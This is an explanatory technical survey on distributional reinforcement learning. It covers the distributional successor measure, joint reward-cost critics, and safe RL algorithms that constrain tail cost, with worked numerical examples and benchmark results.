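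Wiltzer and colleagues then evaluated two new reward functions for which the joint distribution does matter, because each combines both cumulants. One favours paths that keep well clear of the obstacle on the left, and the grid network was more accurate for it. The other favours reaching the parking space quickly, and a particle network was more accurate for it, although some of the particles lay in regions of low probability. Both networks gave good estimates for both reward functions. This single illustration with two rewards shows that the signed method can work with images, but not that it works better than particles.

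No theorem covers the neural version. The proofs by Wiltzer and colleagues and by Kaya and Hashemi assume a separate set of weights for every state, but updating a network on one image also changes its outputs for others.

### Particle learning still lacks a proof

In 2024, Wiltzer and colleagues called the convergence of particle TD learning an important open problem, and it still appears to be open. Haußmann and Kandemir wrote in October 2026 that existing theory covers the Bellman operator but not the learned particles.

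Their own method, the diffusion-based critic from the previous section, comes closer to a guarantee. It keeps a set of particles alongside the diffusion model and moves them to follow it. Apart from the effect of the starting point, their bound on the particles' Wasserstein error is (e + g) / (1 − γ), where e bounds the error of the diffusion model and g is the largest distance between the particles and the model's samples. They do not prove that g is small, so the user has to measure it during training, which does not require the true distribution. With γ = 0.9, a g of 0.1 adds 1 to the bound.

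## The distributional successor measure

A joint critic learns the returns of signals chosen before training. If the operator of the delivery robot later decides that noise matters too, the critic has no estimate of it, and learning has to start again. With a model of where the policy spends its time, the operator can attach rewards and costs to the states afterwards without starting again.

### Expected time in each state

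*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the successor representation, an idea that Dayan introduced in 1993, as the expected discounted occupancy of every future state from a given start. Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives shares that add up to one. The result is the successor measure:

Ψ(s | x) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(Xₜ = s | X₀ = x), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ = 0.9, the starting state gets a share of 0.1, the state one step later gets 0.09, and so on. The mean return of any reward function r that depends only on the state is then a weighted sum:

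V(x) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ Ψ(s | x) r(s), summed over all states s.

If the robot spends an expected share of 0.45 in a region that gives a reward of 1 per step, its mean return is 0.45 / 0.1 = 4.5. A new reward function requires a new sum but no new learning, so researchers call this zero-shot policy evaluation.

Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues proposed in 2017, replace the states with a list of features φ(x), such as the robot's speed or its distance to the nearest person. The critic learns the expected discounted sum of each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the mean return is the sum of the successor features with the same weights. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that someone has to choose the features in advance and may leave out something important. For example, a weighted sum of speed and distance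 can't represent a penalty for noise.

### The occupancy of a single run

A robot starts at a dock and then works in the north or the south wing of a building, again with γ = 0.9. Under the Committed policy, the robot flips a coin when it leaves the dock and stays in the chosen wing forever. Under the Switching policy, it flips a new coin at every step. Both policies have the same successor measure from the dock, with 0.1 on the dock and 0.45 on each wing. The operator now gives a reward of 1 for every step in the north wing.

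| | Committed | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of time in the north wing | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Share in a single run | 0 or 0.9, equally likely | usually between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Mean return | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of the return | 4.5 | 1.03 |
| CVaR of the return at 10% | 0 | about 2.7 |

The successor measure averages over runs before the reward comes in. This preserves the mean return but loses its spread.

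Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, which appeared in the same year as their analysis of grids and particles, keep the runs apart. They define the random occupancy measure of a trajectory as

M(x) = Σ (1 − γ) γᵗ δ(Xₜ), with X₀ = x,

where δ(Xₜ) puts all its mass on the state at step t. This is the sum that defines the successor measure, without the expectation. Each run produces one distribution over states, and a different run may produce a different one. The distributional successor measure is the probability distribution of M(x), and so a distribution over distributions.

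In one example, a policy in a T-shaped maze walks to the fork and then turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 or goes left with probability 1/3. The distributional successor measure assigns these probabilities to three occupancy measures, one for each kind of run. The ordinary successor measure is the weighted average of the three, which matches none of them.

The return of any reward function now follows from the earlier formula with M in place of Ψ:

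G(x) =ᴰ (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ M(s | x) r(s).

The proof groups the terms of the return Σ γᵗ r(Xₜ) by state. The total discount weight on state s is M(s | x) / (1 − γ), so the equation holds in every run. Under Committed, M assigns the north wing 0.9 or 0, and the return is 9 or 0. The same occupancies can be used to compute the CVaR, or any other property of the return distribution, for a reward function introduced after training.

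Strictly speaking, the successor measures of all states together do determine the distributional one. From the north wing, Committed has an expected share of 1 there and Switching has 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, so the complete tables differ even though the entries for the dock agree. With finitely many states, Wiltzer and colleagues recover the one-step transition matrix as

P = (1/γ) (I − (1 − γ) Ψ⁻¹),

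where Ψ is the table of successor measures with one row per starting state. Everything else about the process follows from P, but this route means inverting a matrix with one row per state and then simulating runs. They call it intractable for large problems.

### The Bellman equation for occupancies

The random occupancy measure satisfies a distributional Bellman equation with no reward in it:

M(x) =ᴰ (1 − γ) δ(x) + γM(X′).

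The occupancy measure from a state x gives weight 1 − γ to x and weight γ to the occupancy measure from the next state. If x always leads to the same next state, the distribution at x is a shrunken and shifted copy of the distribution at that next state.

The distributional successor measure can be complicated even in a tiny environment. Wiltzer and colleagues plot it for one with three states, where every step leads to each state with equal probability and γ = 0.5. Each occupancy measure is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three states. The current state gets half of the total weight, which confines the point to a half-size triangle in that state's corner. The next state gets a quarter, which confines the point to a quarter-size triangle inside that one, and so on forever. The possible points form the Sierpiński triangle, a fractal, so the distribution has no density and no finite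 list of points can reproduce it exactly.

The corresponding Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ. The proof follows the one for vector returns, except that it uses the Wasserstein distance twice. The first distance compares two occupancy measures, and the operator shrinks it by γ because both measures put the same mass, 1 − γ, on the current state. The second compares two distributions over occupancy measures, using the first as the distance between individual measures. Repeated updates therefore converge to the true distributional successor measure if the state space is compact, which keeps the distances bounded.

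### Rewards and costs chosen afterwards

With finitely many states, this is the vector Bellman equation with one cumulant per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The vector return lists the discounted number of visits to every state, and multiplying it by 1 − γ gives M. The joint distribution of these visits is enough to evaluate a reward and a cost together, since both are weighted sums of the same vector. If the operator rewards time in the north wing and assigns a cost of 1 to every step in the south wing, Committed produces the (reward, cost) pairs (9, 0) and (0, 9) with equal probability. Under Switching, the reward and the cost also sum to 9, but the pairs cluster around (4.5, 4.5). A reward below 2 together with a cost above 7 occurs in half of the runs under Committed and in fewer than 1% under Switching.

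A map with 100 × 100 positions needs a vector of 10,000 entries, far too many for a grid of support points. High dimension affects particle approximations much less, at least when the error is measured in MMD, and the algorithm of Wiltzer and colleagues uses a version of them.

The return formula requires the reward to be a deterministic function of the state, because an occupancy measure records how much discounted time a run spent in a state but not how many visits made up that time. Wiltzer and colleagues give an example with γ ≈ 0.618, where one visit at step 1 has the same weight as two visits at steps 2 and 3, because γ = γ² + γ³. The occupancy measures are therefore identical, but if each visit gives a random reward from a standard normal distribution, the return has a variance of 0.38 after the single visit and 0.20 after the two visits, since independent draws partly cancel. This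 matters for safety costs, which are often random, such as damage that occurs on one crossing in fifty. The method still works with random rewards if no state can occur twice in a run, which covers problems with a fixed number of steps when the state includes the step number. Including the damage in the state also works, but then someone has to know before training that damage will matter.

### Generative models as atoms

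An algorithm needs a finite way to store a distribution over distributions. Wiltzer and colleagues store m equally weighted atoms for each state, as MD3QN does, but each atom is a distribution over states instead of a vector. A separate neural network represents each atom. Like the generator of a GAN, the network turns random noise into samples, which here are states that a run might visit. They call the collection of atoms a δ-model.

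Training compares the atoms with targets from the Bellman equation. Pooling the state samples from all the atoms before comparing them would not work. Under Committed, the true distribution for the dock is an even mix of (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9). If the model stored two atoms that both equal the average, (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), the pools would match and the loss would be zero, even though both atoms are wrong.

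The loss therefore has two levels. A state kernel κ measures the similarity of two states, and from it the algorithm computes the MMD between any two atoms. A model kernel then turns this distance into a similarity between atoms:

k(θ, θ′) = 1 / √(1 + MMD²(θ, θ′) / σ²),

where σ sets the scale. The loss is a second MMD, computed with k, between the set of atoms and the set of targets. In the example, let κ be 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, with σ = 1. The squared MMD is 1.62 between the two true atoms and 0.405 between either of them and the average. The similarities are then 0.618 and 0.844, and the squared MMD at the upper level is (1 + 0.618)/2 − 2 × 0.844 + 1, or about 0.12. The loss now penalises a model that stores the average twice.

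With the default settings (51 atoms, γ = 0.95), one update works as follows:

1. Take a state x₀ and the next five states x₁ to x₅ from a run of the policy.
2. Draw 32 states from each of the 51 generators at x₀.
3. Build 51 target atoms, also with 32 samples each. Each sample is x₀ with probability 0.05, x₁ with probability 0.05 × 0.95, and so on up to x₄. With the remaining probability of 0.77 it comes from a slowly changing copy of the same generator at x₅.
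4. Compute the MMD between every pair of atoms, then the loss.
5. Change the generators to reduce the loss, and change the state kernel to increase it.

Step 3 uses a five-step Bellman equation instead of a one-step one. With a one-step target, 95% of the samples would come from the model's own guesses and 5% from observed states, which Wiltzer and colleagues found too weak a signal. With five steps, the model supplied roughly 80% of the samples, and training was much more stable. The five observed states enter the target unchanged, so they must come from the policy under evaluation. Learning doesn't require rewards, but each new policy needs new data and its own δ-model.

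The state kernel in step 5 changes during training because the distributions it compares also change, and no fixed kernel suits every stage. A small network maps each state to eight numbers, which the kernel compares. If the network mapped two different states to the same numbers, the loss might miss a difference between them, so Wiltzer and colleagues use an invertible architecture to prevent this. They also reset σ² at every update to the median of the squared distances between atoms.

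The comparisons require a lot of computation. One update on a single starting state involves 102 sets of 32 samples, or about 5.3 million pairs of states, and a batch contains 32 starting states. The loss estimate is also slightly biased, because the model kernel is a nonlinear function of distances that the algorithm estimates from only 32 samples per atom.

### Experiments with the δ-model

Wiltzer and colleagues used two simulated environments. In Windy Gridworld, a point moves through a continuous square while a random wind pushes it towards the corner of its current quadrant. In Pendulum, a motor swings a pole.

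They first checked whether the atoms describe different futures. In Windy Gridworld, a run under a policy that moves at random tends to end up in one corner and stay there. A δ-model with four atoms learned distinct state distributions that reflect these separate futures. They compared it with an ensemble of γ-models, which are generative models of the ordinary successor measure, using the same number of networks but training each independently. All the γ-models learned nearly the same distribution, close to the average over runs. Disagreement within such an ensemble can show uncertainty due to lack of data, but not how much the runs themselves vary.

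The next test was the prediction of returns for reward functions that the model had not seen in training. For Pendulum there were four. One is the usual reward for balancing the pole, and the others stand for constraints that someone might impose later: avoiding the region below the horizon, staying on the left, and not turning counterclockwise. The predicted return distributions captured the main peaks and the range of the true ones. For the quantitative comparison, Wiltzer and colleagues measured the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative distribution functions, between predicted returns and returns from real runs. The three baselines were

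- a learned model of single steps, from which they simulated whole runs,
- the ensemble of γ-models, with one predicted mean return per member, and
- a single point at the true mean return.

The δ-model was substantially more accurate than all three. The ensemble was about as good as the single point. The one-step model should in principle produce correct return distributions, but its errors accumulated over the simulated runs, so its predictions were poor. But it had the same GAN-style architecture as the δ-model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a dynamics model built for the purpose would have done on a system as simple as a pendulum.

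The last experiment ranked two policies in Windy Gridworld by mean return and by CVaR at 40%, under two new reward functions that were each constant within a quadrant. In all four cases, the δ-model's ranking matched the one from the returns of real runs. Under one of the reward functions, the policy with the higher mean had the lower CVaR. A method based on the expected successor measure can rank policies only by their means, so it must get at least one of those two rankings wrong.

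The test was small, with two policies and four atoms. With four atoms, the CVaR at 40% is 0.625 times the lowest predicted return plus 0.375 times the second lowest. With the 51 atoms used for Pendulum, the model cannot give an event a probability between zero and about 2%. In Windy Gridworld, the model also correctly predicted the fraction of runs that would enter a penalised region, which Wiltzer and colleagues present as a way to detect violations of new constraints. They evaluated one reward function at a time and did not test predictions for a reward and a cost together.

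They also varied the design on Pendulum and measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and true returns, averaged over nine starting states and the four reward functions. Accuracy improved as the number of observed steps in the target rose from one to about five, with no clear further improvement up to ten. It also improved as the number of atoms rose from 5 to 51. The adaptive state kernel nearly halved the error compared with a fixed one.

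### Transfer with means and covariances

The covariance recursion of Gimelfarb and colleagues can also handle new rewards, and it needs far less memory than the distributional successor measure. For ten features, the means and covariances take up 65 numbers per state and action. Gimelfarb and colleagues used them to transfer old policies to new tasks while avoiding risk.

The starting point is generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps several policies from earlier tasks. On a new task, it evaluates all of them with the new reward weights, scores each action by the highest value any stored policy attains after taking it, and takes the action with the highest score. The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, and often better than all of them, because it can switch between them from state to state.

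This guarantee applies to mean returns, and Gimelfarb and colleagues show that it can fail for a risk-averse agent, even if every stored policy is risk-averse. Their grid example has two kinds of trap. The stored policies are optimal for a task where both kinds carry a penalty of 20 and a task where both carry no penalty. In the new task, only one kind carries the penalty of 20. Ranking actions by a risk-averse value produces the best risk-averse route, which combines parts of both old routes, but ranking them by mean return does not.

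The risk-averse value is the entropic utility,

U(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

where a negative β penalises bad outcomes more strongly. If every evaluation is within ε of the true utility, they prove that the new policy loses at most 2nε against the best stored policy, where n is the number of steps left. If the stored policies are optimal for their own tasks, the gap to the best possible policy is at most 2n(δ + ε), where δ is the largest difference at any step between the new reward and that of the most similar old task.

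To evaluate quickly, Gimelfarb and colleagues replace the utility with the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The resulting error is part of ε and can be large. In the yard example, the score (reward minus half the cost) is 9 after a crossing and −9 after a fall, with mean 7.2 and variance 29.16. For β = −0.01 the approximation gives 7.05, nearly the same as the exact utility. For β = −0.1 it gives 5.7 instead of 4.9, and for β = −0.5 it gives −0.1 instead of −4.4. It also gives the same value to a policy that scores 1.8 or 12.6 with equal probability, because the mean and variance are the same. The CVaR at 10% is −9 for the yard and 1.8 for the other policy. They acknowledge that their method does not cover CVaR and would be hard to extend to it. A distributional successor measure gives the CVaR directly, but provides no guarantee for combining policies.

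They tested the method in two settings. In one, a grid of four rooms, the agent collected objects whose values changed every 20,000 steps, over 128 tasks, while traps in some cells went off at random and ended the run. The agent's features and covariances came from exact tables. The risk-averse agent collected less reward than ordinary successor features did because it avoided objects near the traps. It failed less often over successive tasks, while the ordinary version failed slightly more often. The risk-averse agent also collected far more reward than two agents that reused old policies without successor features, one of which was risk-aware.

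The other setting was a simulated robot arm that trained on four target positions and had to reach eight others, some of them in regions that caused random penalties. Gimelfarb and colleagues dropped the covariance recursion here because it builds one estimate on top of another, and reusing the same transitions for both adds a bias. Instead, they learned a separate C51 histogram for each feature and ignored the correlations between features, to avoid learning a high-dimensional joint distribution. On the test targets, the risk-averse version failed considerably less often than the risk-neutral one and performed far better than agents without successor features. The marginal variances were evidently enough to identify the dangerous regions in this task, though they would understate the risk in the yard example.

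### Choosing among the outcomes in a dataset

A distributional successor measure describes one policy, so it does not identify the best policy for a new reward. Concurrent work by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, addresses this problem with a similar object. The method uses recorded transitions to learn the distribution of discounted feature sums over all paths the data can support, including paths that join parts of different runs. A diffusion model, DiSPO, generates these sums, called outcomes. Its training target at a state is the state's own features plus γ times an outcome sampled at the next state. A second diffusion model learns which action leads towards a given outcome.

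For a new task, the method uses linear regression to fit reward weights to a few examples of states and rewards. It then searches for the outcome with the highest weighted sum among those that are probable enough in the data, and takes the action that leads towards it.

Zhu and colleagues compared DiSPO with successor-feature methods, learned dynamics models and an agent trained to reach goals, on twelve tasks with simulated robots. DiSPO had the highest average return in eight tasks and tied for the highest in one. In a medium-sized maze with varied data it scored 631, against 418 for the next best method, and in a kitchen task it scored 43 against 11. Results for a hopping robot were mixed. A dynamics model scored 982 at hopping forward, compared with 566 for DiSPO. In three tasks that required combining halves of different recorded runs, DiSPO scored 49, 40 and 66, while two methods that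 cannot combine runs scored zero.

The theory assumes a deterministic environment because DiSPO treats the spread of outcomes as options that the agent can choose between. In a random environment, part of the spread is luck, so DiSPO can choose an action for its best outcome and ignore the risk of a bad one. If the robot at the yard can also take a detour with a certain return of (8, 0), the possible outcomes are (9, 0), (0, 18) and (8, 0). For the score used above, DiSPO would pick (9, 0) and cross the yard. But crossing has a mean score of 7.2 and a CVaR of −9 at 10%, while the detour always scores 8. The maze data contained noisy actions, so the method tolerates some randomness, but Zhu and colleagues expect it to work better without any.

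Later work on successor measures appears to have focused on the expected occupancy. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) trains flow-matching models to generate states from this occupancy. The training target is the observed next state with probability 1 − γ and otherwise a sample from the model itself, so the model mixes all runs into a single distribution. *Value Flows* models how the return varies between runs, but only for a single reward.

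*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends zero-shot methods to objectives that are nonlinear in the occupancy. It builds on forward-backward representations, which store the successor measures of many policies as products of two matrices and are used to retrieve a policy for each new reward. The retrieved policies may all be deterministic, which is enough for ordinary rewards, but an objective such as visiting every state equally often can require random choices. The nonlinear objectives still depend only on the expected occupancy, so Committed and Switching score equally from the dock. An operator who wants the robot to visit both wings in every run would need the distribution over single runs, which separates Committed, where no run visits both, from Switching, where almost every run does.

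## Estimating joint tail risk from reward and cost

With one reward and one cost, every outcome in the joint return distribution is a pair. Suppose that a critic stores ten equally weighted return vectors for a delivery robot's current state and next action:

| Number of vectors | Reward return | Cost return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 12 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

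Two separate critics could estimate the mean reward, 8, and the mean cost, 6. Other quantities depend on which reward occurs with which cost.

### Risk measures that use the pairs

The probability of a joint tail event is the share of vectors that meet all its conditions. The probability that the reward is at most 2 and the cost is at least 20 is 0.1, because only (2, 30) meets both conditions.

The expected cost given a high reward shows whether the robot tends to incur high costs when it earns high rewards. Six vectors have a reward of at least 10, and their mean cost is 20/6, or about 3.3, which is below the overall mean of 6. The two vectors with a reward of at most 2 have a mean cost of 15, so high costs mostly accompany bad runs.

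The covariance of −10 is consistent with this, but it reduces the whole table to one number. The vector (12, 20) combines the highest reward with a large cost and adds 5.6 to the covariance, but the other vectors make the total negative.

The joint distribution also gives the CVaR of a score R − wC for a weight w that the operator chooses later. With w = 0.5, the worst fifth of outcomes is (2, 30) and (0, 0), with scores of −13 and 0, so the CVaR at 20% is −6.5. With w = 1, the worst fifth is (2, 30) and (12, 20), with scores of −28 and −8, so the CVaR is −18. For any weight of zero or more, the CVaR at 20% is the smaller of 1 − 15w and 7 − 25w. The two lines cross at w = 0.6, where the run with the highest reward, (12, 20), enters the worst fifth. A scalar critic trained on R − 0.5C would give the CVaR only for w = 0.5.

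### Why a vector has no single quantile

The CVaR of a score averages the outcomes beyond a quantile, which requires ordering the outcomes from worst to best. Vectors have no such order. For example, the (reward, cost) pair (2, 30) has both more reward and more cost than (0, 0), so neither is clearly worse. Haußmann and Kandemir say joint critics have relied on particles partly because there is no standard multivariate quantile.

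One could choose thresholds (r, c) such that 20% of runs have a reward of at most r and a cost of at least c. In the table, three pairs reach 20% and cannot be made stricter without falling below 20%: (2, 0), (8, 5) and (12, 20). The runs that meet these thresholds have average outcomes of (1, 15), (6, 13.3) and (7, 25), respectively. Any of these averages could be used to describe the bad cases.

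Multivariate versions of CVaR resolve this in different ways. The simplest takes the CVaR of each component separately, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 25. It needs only the marginals, but it averages reward over the two runs with the lowest rewards and cost over the two runs with the highest costs, which are not the same runs. Another version averages the outcomes beyond a joint threshold, as above. This keeps each run's reward paired with its cost, but requires choosing a threshold or reporting the results for all of them.

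A third version avoids vector quantiles by comparing scores. It accepts a policy if the CVaR of its score is at least as high as a reference policy's for every weight in an agreed range. Suppose the reference returns (10, 0) in four runs out of five and (0, 12) in the fifth, so its CVaR at 20% is −12w. The robot's policy meets this condition for weights up to 1/3 but not above. The operator has to agree on a range of weights, which may be easier than agreeing on a single weight, but checking the whole range requires the joint distribution.

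### Separate critics in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning mostly avoids these difficulties because its limits apply to cost alone. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximises the expected reward while the expected cost stays below a limit d. A common training method puts a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

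E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the expected cost is above d and falls while it is below. The expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums over the expected occupancy from the previous section, so the Committed and Switching policies would count as equally good when starting from the dock, whatever the reward and cost functions.

Actor-critic methods train a policy network, the actor, alongside their critics. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, safe versions usually learn separate critics for reward and cost. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* argues for this separation because a single critic for reward minus a penalty mixes two different signals. The problem is worse when the multiplier λ changes, because each change alters the quantity that a combined critic has to predict.

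Some methods share part of the network between the reward and cost critics. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) feeds the state through one encoder and trains both critics with a combined loss. The critics still output two expected values, so the network doesn't estimate how reward and cost vary together.

### From Gaussian to quantile cost critics

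A limit on the expected cost permits rare disasters if the other runs are cheap enough. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits the CVaR of the cost instead. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The original cost critic estimates the mean μ and variance v of the cost return, and computes the CVaR as if the distribution were Gaussian:

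CVaR_α = μ + (φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α) √v,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 0.1 this is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations.

The Gaussian formula can underestimate or overestimate CVaR. If a run costs 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, the CVaR at 1% is 100, but the formula gives about 27.5. If a run costs 0 or 40 with equal probability, the CVaR at 10% is 40, but the formula gives about 55, more than any run can cost. Real costs may resemble the first case more often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found a heavy-tailed cost distribution in its navigation task, but a standard method for inferring costs from preferences learned a roughly symmetric one. The closer a learned distribution was to the true one, the better the policy kept to the intended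 limit.

*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) stores quantiles of the cost return, but uses them only to compute the mean and the mean square. Later methods, including a 2023 version of WCSAC, compute the CVaR directly by averaging the highest quantiles.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) found that a good estimate of tail cost is not enough if the agent never tries the safe option. In its maze, a short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard beforehand. A longer path always costs 4. The agent must keep its CVaR, the mean cost over the worst 5% of outcomes, to at most 5. With a guard probability of 0.15, the short path has an expected cost of 4.7, so an agent that only had to keep its mean cost to at most 5 may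 take it, but the path's CVaR is 20.

SAC with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier (SAC-Lagrangian) took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC learned the long path in 60% of its runs, and in the rest it could get stuck without taking either path. McCarthy and colleagues' algorithm, ORAC, learned the long path in every run. With a guard probability of 0.1, WCSAC learned the long path in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. ORAC has two ordinary reward critics and several quantile critics for cost. While collecting data, it uses disagreement among the critics to shift its actions towards those that might have a high reward or a low tail cost.

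McCarthy and colleagues also tested ORAC on controlling the temperature of a building during random power cuts. The limit on the 5% CVaR of the cost was 720. ORAC (703) and WCSAC (700) stayed within it, while SAC-Lagrangian (861) exceeded it. ORAC had a higher reward than WCSAC, at −1,299 compared with −1,418. A power cut affects both the energy demand behind the reward and the temperature behind the cost, but neither critic represents the fact that the two effects come from the same event. McCarthy and colleagues therefore measured performance during power cuts separately. In those periods, ORAC had 7% fewer temperature violations than WCSAC and left about 5% less energy demand unmet.

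COX-Q, the algorithm in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, uses quantile critics for both reward and cost. For each, it pools and sorts the quantiles from all critics. It can then drop the highest reward quantiles and the lowest cost quantiles to counter overoptimistic estimates. The two sets remain separate and can't be paired afterwards, because the 0.9 quantiles of reward and cost generally describe different runs.

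In simulated driving, COX-Q had 12 collisions in 2,000 test runs at an intersection without traffic lights, compared with 33 for SAC-Lagrangian and 18 for a version with ORAC-style exploration. The difference between 12 and 18 is about one standard error, and each algorithm was trained only once. Collisions alone are also a poor summary of performance. In an overtaking task, COX-Q had 99 collisions and the ORAC-style version had 97, but the ORAC-style version failed to reach the goal in time in 887 runs and COX-Q in none.

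*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines one quantile critic for cost with several ordinary reward critics, which receive random noise during training so that they stay different from one another. The multiplier depends on the CVaR of the costs in recent complete episodes rather than on the cost critic's estimate, because a critic that underestimated the tail early in training would keep the penalty too low.

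Keswani and colleagues also bound the error of the CVaR estimate. If the root mean squared error of the quantiles is δ, the CVaR at level ε is off by at most δ/√ε. The bound grows as ε shrinks because the whole error could fall in the tail, which contains only a fraction ε of the quantiles. With δ = 2, the bound is 4 for the worst quarter of cases and 20 for the worst hundredth. Their algorithm had the lowest mean cost in seven of ten benchmark tasks, including one tie, but mean costs do not show whether it controlled the tail.

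### Cost tails after training

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the tail directly in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with a separate cost signal. They set a budget of 25 for the total cost of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest total costs. This average estimates the CVaR at 10%, and they called a policy tail-safe if it was at most 25.

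They first tested five standard algorithms that limit the expected cost, on three navigation tasks where a robot has to avoid hazards. No policy was tail-safe, and the average cost in the worst tenth ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The table gives the results for one task, PointGoal1, averaged over three or four training runs.

| Algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at 10% |
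|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO kept its mean cost within the limit of 25, but its worst episodes had costs more than five times that limit. The other four methods failed to keep even their mean cost below 25.

Tetteh and Fleming then made the constraints stricter, in 38 training runs on two of the navigation tasks. They tried four approaches:

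- a critic that predicts whether the robot can stay safe from a given state
- adding the remaining budget to the state
- a multiplier that responds to the costliest recent episodes
- a cost critic with 32 quantiles.

All four failed. As the penalty grew, their return fell towards zero, but the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above roughly 130. The quantile critic estimated the tail of the cost for every state and action, but this did not bring the tail under control.

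Results differed on tasks where a robot must walk or run below a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, their adaptation of ORAC, on four such tasks. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of them and in four of five runs on the other. Their own version of WCSAC, with the Gaussian formula, was tail-safe on two tasks but had CVaRs of 34 and 180 on the other two. On the two tasks where they removed parts of OQ-SAC, a version that penalised only the mean cost was also tail-safe, so controlling the tail there did not even require a distribution of the cost.

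They explain the difference between the tasks by the share of episodes with both a low cost and a high return. On two of the speed-limit tasks, at least 99.5% of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within the budget, with a median return above 2,900. In the navigation task PointGoal2, the safe episodes had a return of almost zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the evaluation. At least one method controlled the tail on every speed-limit task, but none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

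They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number:

| Hazards | Mean return | Episodes within budget | Mean return of those episodes | CVaR of cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

The second, third and fourth columns together give the mean return of the episodes that exceeded the budget. With eight hazards it is about 26.3, close to the 27.7 for safe episodes, so the robot gained nothing by running into hazards. With 16 hazards it is about 10, twice the mean for safe episodes. The marginal distributions of return and cost cannot show this change. The result for two hazards, where the robot achieved nothing and still had a large tail cost, shows how much a single training run can distort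 this comparison.

Tetteh and Fleming obtained these joint quantities without a joint critic. Each complete episode produces one pair of return and cost, so running a trained policy 100 times yields 100 samples of the joint distribution from the start of the task. A critic is useful when running the policy is dangerous or expensive, or when the agent needs an estimate for its current state.

The critic's estimate also differs from the episode total because it discounts future costs. With the discount factor set to 0.99, a violation 500 steps ahead counts for 0.7% of its actual cost. Even an exact estimate of the discounted cost at the start of an episode can therefore be a poor predictor of whether the whole episode will stay within the budget.

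### When separate critics are enough

A limit on cost alone depends only on the marginal distribution of the cost, so it does not require a joint critic. Separate critics for reward and cost are easier to train, because one-dimensional quantiles need no kernel or two-dimensional grid. The designer can also treat the two signals differently, as ORAC does with mean critics for reward and quantile critics for cost.

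Separate critics can provide a cautious bound on joint risk. The CVaR of R − wC is never lower than the CVaR of R minus w times the CVaR of C, and the two are equal when the worst rewards and the worst costs occur in the same runs. For the ten vectors at the start of this section, the bound at 20% is 1 − 25w, or −11.5 for w = 0.5, while the true value is −6.5. The probability of a joint tail event is also never higher than the probability of its least likely condition. An operator who only wants to avoid underestimating the risk can use these bounds.

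However, the bounds may exclude good policies. An operator who required a CVaR of at least −10 and relied on the bounds would reject the robot's policy, although it meets the requirement. The marginals are also not always enough to check a requirement. Suppose the robot has to deliver its package and stay within the cost budget in at least 95% of runs. If it delivers in 97% of runs and stays within the budget in 97%, it does both in somewhere between 94% and 97%, so whether it meets the requirement depends on the joint distribution.

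Few methods learn the joint distribution of reward and cost. WCSAC, ORAC, COX-Q and the algorithm of Keswani and colleagues all keep separate critics. No published safe reinforcement learning algorithm appears to have a joint critic of reward and cost that has been compared with separate distributional critics on a standard safety benchmark. The closest evidence comes from general methods for vector returns. Zhang and colleagues tested MD3QN in a maze with several constraints and found that the joint distribution helped, but they had designed the maze for that purpose. Haußmann and Kandemir tested their joint critic on four simulated robot tasks. It had the most accurate return distribution on three of them, but its policies earned about as much reward as those trained with other critics.

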